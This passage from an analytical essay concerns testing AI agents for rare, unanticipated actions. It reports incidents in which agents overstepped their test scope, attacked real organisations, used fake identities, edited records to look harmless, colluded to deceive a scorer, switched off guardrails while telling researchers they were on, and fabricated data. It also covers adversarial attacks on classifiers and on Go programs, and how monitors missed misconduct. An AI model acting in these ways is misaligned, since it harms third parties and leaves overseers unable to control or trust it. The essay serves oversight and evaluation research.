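This measure has a serious drawback for overseers, because it depends on the systems making mistakes. At 99% accuracy, each system makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 items, and a single shared mistake moves κ by about 0.1. If both systems get everything right, as the assistant and the agent did on their first 1,000 requests, the formula becomes 0/0. The measure also counts any two failures on the same item as agreement, even if the assistant files a claim under the wrong heading and the agent pays it twice.

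### Inputs designed to reveal a difference

Testers can also search for items on which systems disagree. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte did this in *Controversial Stimuli*, also from 2020. They took several programs that recognise handwritten digits and adjusted an image by computer until one program classified it with high confidence as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. Then they asked people what they saw. At most one of the two programs can match a person's answer, so each such image counts against at least one of them.

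Nearly all of the programs did well on ordinary digits, so those images revealed little about which one was most like a person. The programs differed more on the controversial images. The one that best predicted people's answers had learned what each digit typically looks like, not just how to tell digits apart, but no program predicted those answers fully.

An overseer could search in the same way for requests that an old agent and a new one handle differently. People would then have much less to read, because they would need to judge only those requests. But as in CoinRun, the search would miss any mistake that both agents make.

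Another method needs only one model. In colour science, two lights are *metamers* if they are physically different but look the same to people. In *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues made the equivalent for neural networks. They started with noise and adjusted it until, at a given stage of the network, it produced nearly the same activity as a real picture or sound. The later stages therefore received almost no information that could distinguish the two.

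When Feather and colleagues made metamers by matching a late stage of the network, people often couldn't recognise them. A network might treat an image that looks like static as the same picture of a dog. Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, which suggests that some of the differences each network ignores are specific to that network and not required by the task. A network's similarity to brain activity on standard benchmarks didn't predict how recognisable its metamers were, so the test measured something the usual comparisons had missed.

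*Adversarial examples* are the best-known inputs of this kind. They are ordinary inputs changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but the change makes a model give a different answer. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph that a classifier had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

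In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that slight changes to a picture can fool a classifier because it relies on informative patterns that people don't use. They changed pictures slightly so that a classifier would mislabel them, then trained a new classifier on those pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The faint patterns added by the changes must therefore contain real information about what a picture shows.

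This helps to explain how two systems can agree on nearly every ordinary picture. One system uses shapes that people can see, and the other partly uses faint patterns. In ordinary pictures, these shapes and patterns almost always occur together, unless somebody changes one without the other, as in the panda photograph. Researchers have found that some adversarial pictures also mislead people who see them for less than a tenth of a second, though people can correct the error with more time.

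### Surprising moves in Go

All these inputs require only a label or a choice. The board game Go better shows how ranges of action differ, because players choose among hundreds of legal moves under the same rules.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. One part of AlphaGo had learned from human games to estimate which moves people would make. It put the probability that a person would play move 37 of the second game at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway, because its search and its practice against itself favoured it. Commentators at first thought the move might be a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

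The move was legal, and any beginner could have placed the stone. Strong players, like the assistant with the password file, had the affordance but apparently rarely had the option.

An action that looks improbable can also come from a person. AlphaGo also gave Lee's 78th move in the fourth game a probability of about one in 10,000. It responded badly and lost. A person's range of action can also grow once somebody has shown that an action works, and people have since learned from the machines. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had played before in the same position.

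By 2023, Go programs such as KataGo were stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published that year, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but human amateurs could beat it easily.

Their program wasn't good at Go, but it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger in time to save the ring, though a moderately experienced human player would have. The trick also worked against other strong programs. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo without a computer's help.

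No average score would have revealed this weakness. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but hardly any against an opponent that played so strangely. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including training against the trick and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with new versions of the same trick.

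The Go results come from opponents that searched deliberately for a weakness, so they don't show how often KataGo would blunder against ordinary players. The closest equivalent for an office agent is probably someone who sends it fraudulent invoices until one gets through. But KataGo's weakness existed before anyone looked for it, and neither its superhuman results nor its human-like handling of ordinary positions gave any sign of it.

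### Different routes to the same result

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (November 2025), Zora Wang, Yijia Shao and colleagues recorded people and AI agents doing the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They then reduced each recording to a series of steps to compare how people and agents worked.

The agents and the people often took the same steps at a coarse level, but their methods were very different. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, where people usually work by hand in an application and look at the result as they go. The agents finished 88.3% faster, but their work was of lower quality, and they sometimes hid a failure by making up data.

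Such differences in method affect which actions are easy to take. Someone who fixes a spreadsheet by hand changes one cell at a time and sees each change. An agent that writes a program can change 10,000 cells with a single command, and a mistake in that command will affect them all. Even if both deliver the same correct spreadsheet on every test, the agent could cause a much larger accident, and an overseer who compares only the finished files would not learn this.

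Made-up data is more troubling because it can look like success. If the agent can't read a receipt and enters a plausible amount, it will get full marks on a form that records only whether the claim arrived. People also invent figures, but catching this means comparing the claim with the receipt, which the office may never have needed to do for an assistant it trusted.

### Difference in kind and the effect of scale

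Knowing that two systems differ in kind sometimes helps a tester decide where to look. Centaur's memory for digits follows directly from how a language model handles text, and an agent's habit of writing programs follows from the tools it has. But nobody predicted KataGo's weakness to a ring of stones in Go from the fact that it is a neural network, and changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. Classifiers with different designs also made similar errors, so what a system learns from may matter as much as its design.

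Larger models trained on more data have become more like people in some respects. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reported in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* that the best classifiers matched or beat people on most of the distorted pictures in the study. The classifiers still made different errors from people, but in many cases the errors overlapped more when the training set was ten to 1,000 times larger.

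Other measures have moved in the opposite direction. In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues compared which parts of a picture people and 84 classifiers relied on to recognise an object. As classifiers became more accurate, the parts they relied on became less like those people used. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If an office uses one model to check another, both may therefore miss the same errors.

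Oh and Gobet trained 14 models on human choices. On new participants in familiar experiments, the scores of eight of these models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, differed by only 0.028. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, they differed by 0.244, and the largest models did best. Anyone who had looked only at the familiar experiments would have concluded that size hardly mattered. Only three of the 14 models predicted the unfamiliar experiments better than the best model without this training, so most of the benefit of learning from human choices didn't carry over to unfamiliar experiments.

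Developers also put the models people use through a later stage of training, which teaches them to follow requests and solve problems. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested many models on a dataset 3.5 times the size of Psych-101 and found that this stage consistently made them worse at predicting human behaviour, across model families and sizes. Predicting people isn't the same as acting like them, as the slot-machine example showed. But every office agent has been through this stage, so evidence that a large text-predicting model resembles people may not apply to the product built from it.

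## Unanticipated actions recorded in 2026

Most of the comparisons so far come from experiments, in which researchers chose the situation and knew roughly what they were looking for. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that agents had acted against real people or companies during tests meant to affect only simulated targets. Nobody had designed these tests to produce that behaviour, so the reports are a kind of field evidence about the agents' range of action.

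Most of the incidents happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises, a standard type of cybersecurity test. The tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on a computer in a simulated network and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. The agents therefore had permission to attack the intended target, but when it was difficult or impossible to reach, they attacked something else.

### Ten runs out of 122

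AISI's *Incident Report* describes a single evaluation that compared an older simulated network with a new one. AISI ran it 122 times across seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

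In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

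AISI had made the conditions permissive to find out the most that the models could do. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but it had no explicit rule about using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete without going out of scope. But AISI points out that some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

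The overseers had assumed that agents would use the internet to fetch tools. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed an instruction not to deceive people. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as the models improved. Security staff discovered the behaviour on 28 July when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the full set with automated scans and expert reading.

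Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. However, the runs weren't independent. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. The first case may therefore have made some of the others more likely.

AISI asks readers to be cautious. It observed a few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. It also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world, and describes its analysis so far as mixed. When it published, AISI was planning an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models, but they had not yet settled its scope.

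### Three models and the signs that a target was real

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

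Each prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests, believed this, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

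- Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package in a public software library. It wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then argued that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. It spent most of the session trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used access details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
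- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 other targets after losing contact with its own. It broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about both points. It had replayed the research model's session many times from the moment the model recognised the real company. The model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If whatever kept it going through the first ten actions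 also kept it going later, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident in transcripts that the July search had missed. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times, and in the meantime it got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

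Anthropic then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated filter first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. METR has agreed to investigate all four, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from before and after the incidents.

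### Agents that found one another

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a flag as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way.

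OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon learned how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained that way, so they worked together on ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually check how the agents had obtained their flags.

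Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. A tester who runs one agent at a time can't see such behaviour, because it depends partly on messages from other agents. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents cooperated because their training had included working with other agents in certain cases. METR didn't investigate this.

OpenAI had received a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by earlier agents caused an outage in a service that the agents shared. OpenAI investigated and replaced the service, which erased the messages that agents had left there. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the following evening agents were exchanging messages again. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

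METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. It warns that the model's descriptions were sometimes too favourable to the agents, and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. An incident record is less reliable if the agent can edit it, although the cases METR found were small and obvious trials.

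The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish this, among other things. We would learn more about the agents' range of action from this than from any other part of the inquiry.

### How incidents become public

In September, OpenAI published six more cases from its training and testing. Legal Reader describes several of them. One agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to obtain a citation. Another secretly tried to reach a government database, then made up information to finish its task. An unreleased research model wrote instructions in its notes telling itself to ignore its normal limits.

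In the case most like the office agent's login, a model was looking for the answer to a routine question about earnings in a California county when it found an exposed access key and used it without permission. Legal Reader doesn't give the total number of runs for any of the six cases, so the cases don't show how often models take such actions.

*OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 22 October 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had disabled their safeguards and told researchers the safeguards were still on. This may be one of the six September cases or a separate one.

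Before OpenAI had announced another incident, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it was similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A list of published incidents therefore can't be used to count how often they occur, though leaving out similar ones may be a reasonable way to decide what counts as news.

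METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects what the companies chose to publish more than how their agents behave. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. Some agents escaped their test environments largely to tell people that they had finished a task. The blogger thezvi points out that overseers found out about these escapes because the agents announced them, and might never learn about an agent that escaped for another reason.

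Publication is also mostly voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a framework for disclosing such incidents, but quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these incidents.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

AISI's ten runs in 122 are 8.2%, and Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs are about 0.002%. These rates don't show how much more likely AISI's agents were to misbehave, partly because Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs. The first rate is nearly 4,000 times the second, but counting runs for both reduces the ratio to about 1,900.

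The totals are a bigger problem because they count different things. All of AISI's agents had an open internet connection and the same hard challenge. Anthropic's total counts runs in which a model *could* have reached the internet, and Anthropic doesn't report how many models found a way out while stuck on a task they couldn't solve. If only 73 of the 141,006 runs were like that, the six bad runs would give a rate of 8.2%, the same as AISI's. With 30 such runs, the rate would be 20%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.6%.

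Anthropic's September search shows that such a rate may have little to do with behaviour. Adding the January incident raised the number of bad runs from six to seven, while the number of transcripts rose from 141,006 to about 481 million. The apparent rate therefore fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though Anthropic had found another incident. Most of the added transcripts came from situations that might never have led a model to attack anybody.

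The organisations also used different thresholds. AISI counted any distinct action outside the scope of the test, including failed attempts. Anthropic's July count required unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, so it might have excluded many of AISI's 19 actions. AISI's experts could review all 122 runs closely, whereas Anthropic relied on an automated search that missed a set of transcripts. The results also depend on the mix of models. Without Mythos 5, AISI would have had one bad run in 79.

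The participation rate for a single incident depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% joined in. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents that used the board during the period. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the attackers were 3.5% of the total, and if it launched more, the figure would be lower. The first rate gives some indication of how agents act once their peers have started an attack, while the last partly depends on how many agents found the board.

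### Faulty tests or a wider range of action

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to faults in the tests. The models had instructions to attack something, no clear boundary and a false assurance that nothing they reached was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, since one partner had built all the environments.

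Opus 4.7 fits this explanation fairly well. Anthropic replayed the model's session from around the point where the model found the real company. In about 69% of replays, the model interacted with the company's systems, though often only to read pages or data. Adding a record showing the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model's main mistake seems to have been about permission, and clearer permissions would have helped.

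When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending, without penalty, a task it could no longer complete, the model used it within four turns in every replay that started when its target went offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to use such a command eight times, but the command was broken. A person whose exit button didn't work could stop typing or phone somebody, but these agents had nobody to ask, and the software kept prompting them for another action.

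Mythos 5's actions are harder to excuse. In replays, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, the same as without the signs. Only a blunt statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns.

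Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also regrets that in July it described what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the session on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions.

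The OpenAI agents had less reason to be confused about their permissions. METR found that the instructions clearly limited them to one method, and that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope before they joined it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes, among other lessons, that reward hacking, meaning earning a score in an unintended way, is common in training and testing, and that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse.

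A misconfigured test can make an action available to an agent, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent takes it. In AISI's evaluation, five of the seven models never overstepped in conditions where Mythos 5 did so repeatedly. An agent that attacks strangers only when its test is misconfigured still has that behaviour within its range of action.

It is less certain whether that range is wider than a human tester's. Anthropic says the effort Mythos 5 had to put into its package would probably have shown a human participant that this was no longer an exercise. Most people would surely agree that a professional who couldn't finish an exercise wouldn't invent identities to pressure a stranger. But nobody put human testers in the same environments, so there is no human rate to compare with the agents'. Human testers also work under contracts and criminal law, get tired, and don't have thousands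 of copies attempting the same task at once.

Human testers would, however, have thought of most of these actions. Security professionals are familiar with inventing an identity to win someone's trust. A professional tester would think of using fake identities and reject the idea, unlike the office assistant, who never thought of using the password. The incidents are therefore better evidence that these agents lack some human inhibitions than that they can invent strategies beyond human imagination. None of the incidents is an example of the strong uncontainability that Yudkowsky described.

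Anthropic was surprised even though it had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models and had published examples. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope, and this situation produced the faults in a more severe form. AISI likewise knew that attackers deceive people but hadn't expected its agents to do so without instructions.

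### Possible actions and frequent ones

One confirmed incident is enough to show that a system can take an action in a real situation without anyone asking for it, even if a thousand tests elsewhere find nothing. It doesn't show how likely the action was, since the incident may have been a fluke. In replays, Mythos 5 went out of bounds 45% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 69% of the time. These rates suggest that, once the agents were in those situations, they had roughly an even chance or higher of going out of bounds. The rates don't apply to a fresh start, because the replays began partway through a session, when the model had already spent a long time pursuing its task.

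To find out how often an action will happen in ordinary use, an overseer would have to multiply its probability in each situation by how often that situation arises, and add up the results:

P(action) = Σ P(s) × π(action | s).

An incident record with replays provides some information about π for one situation s, but hardly any about P(s). An agent might take an action half the time when its task is impossible, its exit is broken and a real company's system is open to it. The overall rate of that action would still depend on how often users create those conditions, which could be once in a hundred sessions or once in ten million.

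Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because most users don't tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its released products have safeguards that the tests lacked. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident. Both claims are plausible, but safeguards can fail. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 session, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when it wasn't shown that reasoning.

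There are also reports of unanticipated actions outside tests. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, says that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without consent. The summary is AI-generated and doesn't give the number of sessions in which no files disappeared, so it can't be used to calculate a rate either. But these users weren't running security tests, and in simulations that Anthropic built after its own incidents, models also pushed past boundaries during ordinary software work. This suggests that such actions aren't limited to cybersecurity exercises, although the most dramatic examples come from them.

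## Estimating how often a rare action will occur

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent will take an action is to run it many times and count. Suppose the office agent completes 1,000 runs, chosen at random from the kind of work it will do, and never uses anyone else's password. If each run independently had a probability p of including that action, the chance of not seeing it in n runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) for small p. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so n runs without the action are hard to reconcile with any rate above 3/n, a bound statisticians call the *rule of three*. For the office agent's 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.3%.

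For 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%. If the supplier sells the same agent to other companies and it handles 10 million requests, that rate would mean 30,000 misused passwords. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. To lower the limit to one expected case in 10 million requests, testers would need 30 million clean runs, or three for every request the agent will handle.

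The 3 in 3/n comes from accepting a 5% chance of being misled. A tester who accepts only a 0.1% chance has to use 6.9/n. A single failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, so one misused password in 1,000 runs is compatible with a rate of almost 0.5%.

A small number of runs without overstepping therefore shows very little. Five of the models in AISI's July evaluation never overstepped, but they had only 44 runs between them. Even if those runs were independent and the five models interchangeable, the results would be consistent with a rate of 6.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 3% of its runs, so the figures don't show that any of the five is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

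Independence is often the weakest assumption. Suppose the 1,000 runs are 100 repeats of each of ten situations, and the situation alone determines whether the agent takes the password. The tester has then sampled only ten situations, so up to 26% of the situations in real use could still lead to the theft.

### The limits of testing alone

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a commonly quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. According to the paper, this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take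 three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut the test to about 340 years.

Testers also repair the faults they find, which should make failures rarer. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054 units, less than four times as long after nearly 12 times as much testing.

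Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it makes less difference. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistical models can't overcome this, because the failures contain too little information.

A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes, and testing can give confidence in the repair only if the software is run for a long time afterwards. This is especially true of language models, because the usual repair is more training, and emergent misalignment shows how widely that can change a model's behaviour. If the supplier retrains the office agent to leave passwords alone, the old version's 1,000 clean runs are only weak evidence about what else the new version will do.

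In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but said they had set no fixed limit on the failure rates that testing can establish. Other authors had commonly cited them as saying that testing could never establish a rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini replied that what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and how much people know about similar systems.

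Cheaper computing has since made much longer tests possible. According to Littlewood and Strigini, other doubts matter more in these longer tests, such as whether the testing software is trustworthy and whether the *oracle*, the procedure that decides if each result was correct, makes mistakes. For an office agent, the oracle is whoever or whatever reads the logs. If the reader recognises only 80% of password thefts, the upper limit on the rate of theft after 1,000 apparently clean runs rises from 0.3% to 0.375%. If the reader fills in a form that has no entry for whose login the agent used, even a billion apparently clean runs set no limit on that rate.

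### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to capture this by measuring the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a single sample of the model's response to a fixed input shows a given behaviour. Two inputs may both get acceptable answers on the first try, even if one would produce the bad behaviour once in 1,000 samples and the other once in a billion.

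The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of inputs from those expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. For each of the ten highest scores, work out the fraction of the sample that scores at least as high. Plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller fraction, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score there and convert it back into a probability.

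Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but the score can take any value, so extending the line never produces an impossible probability. A probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, a probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that largest value approaches one of three families, whatever the distribution of the individual values. For the Gumbel family, one of the three, the logarithm of the fraction of scores above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold increases. Jones and colleagues defend choosing this family by analogy with how regularly a language model's prediction error falls with more training. The analogy is only suggestive, so the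 case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts turn out to be right.

Let a be the slope of the line and b its intercept. The score that only one input in n reaches then satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b, so ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, because high scores are rare. The paper prints the second formula with −b in place of +b, which doesn't follow from the first and is apparently a slip. Converting the score back into a probability gives

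−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by the same number. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 inputs and finds that the top 1 in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the top 1 in 1,000 has p = 0.001. To keep the arithmetic short, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold step multiplies −ln p by 0.75.

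| Inputs at least this risky | −ln p | p | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.05 | forecast |

So among 100,000 inputs the tester should expect one that produces the behaviour about 2% of the time, though no input in the sample did so more than about 0.1% of the time. With the misprinted sign, the calculation would have given 99%. The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. If the top 1 in 1,000 had p = 0.002, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be about 6%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because the line depends on only ten inputs and another sample would contain different ones.

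Many low-risk inputs can together matter more than the riskiest single input. If 100,000 users each send one request with an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the behaviour will almost certainly occur at least once, and will occur about ten times on average. Jones and colleagues call the probability of at least one occurrence the *aggregate risk*, and calculate it as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that it could be high even when no single request was likely to produce the behaviour.

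### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000, for two of Anthropic's Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They report that the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

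On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 240 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Yet 72% of the forecasts were wrong by a factor of less than ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, because the researchers mainly measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence. Confusing a chance of one in a billion with one in a million hardly matters to a small office, but it could matter to a company that answers billions of requests.

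Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Even multiplying every forecast by ten for safety wouldn't cover the largest underestimates.

A smaller experiment came closer to what an overseer would want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 or more per request, and counted how many contained a keyword that marked useful instructions. The method's forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some trials, no request in the initial sample produced the keyword more than half the time, but at least one in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those trials and would have failed to warn the developer in the rest.

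Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer to each question were off by five percentage points on average and too low 24% of the time. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the initial sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. They also accept that choosing "resist the shutdown" from two options is very different from actually resisting a shutdown.

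None of these tests covered a change in the type of input. A sample drawn from past conversations can resemble ordinary use, but users may later behave differently, and attackers adapt to the model. The tests also checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many inputs as the initial sample contained. Jones and colleagues think the line could be extended to billions of inputs, which is too many for anyone to check in advance.

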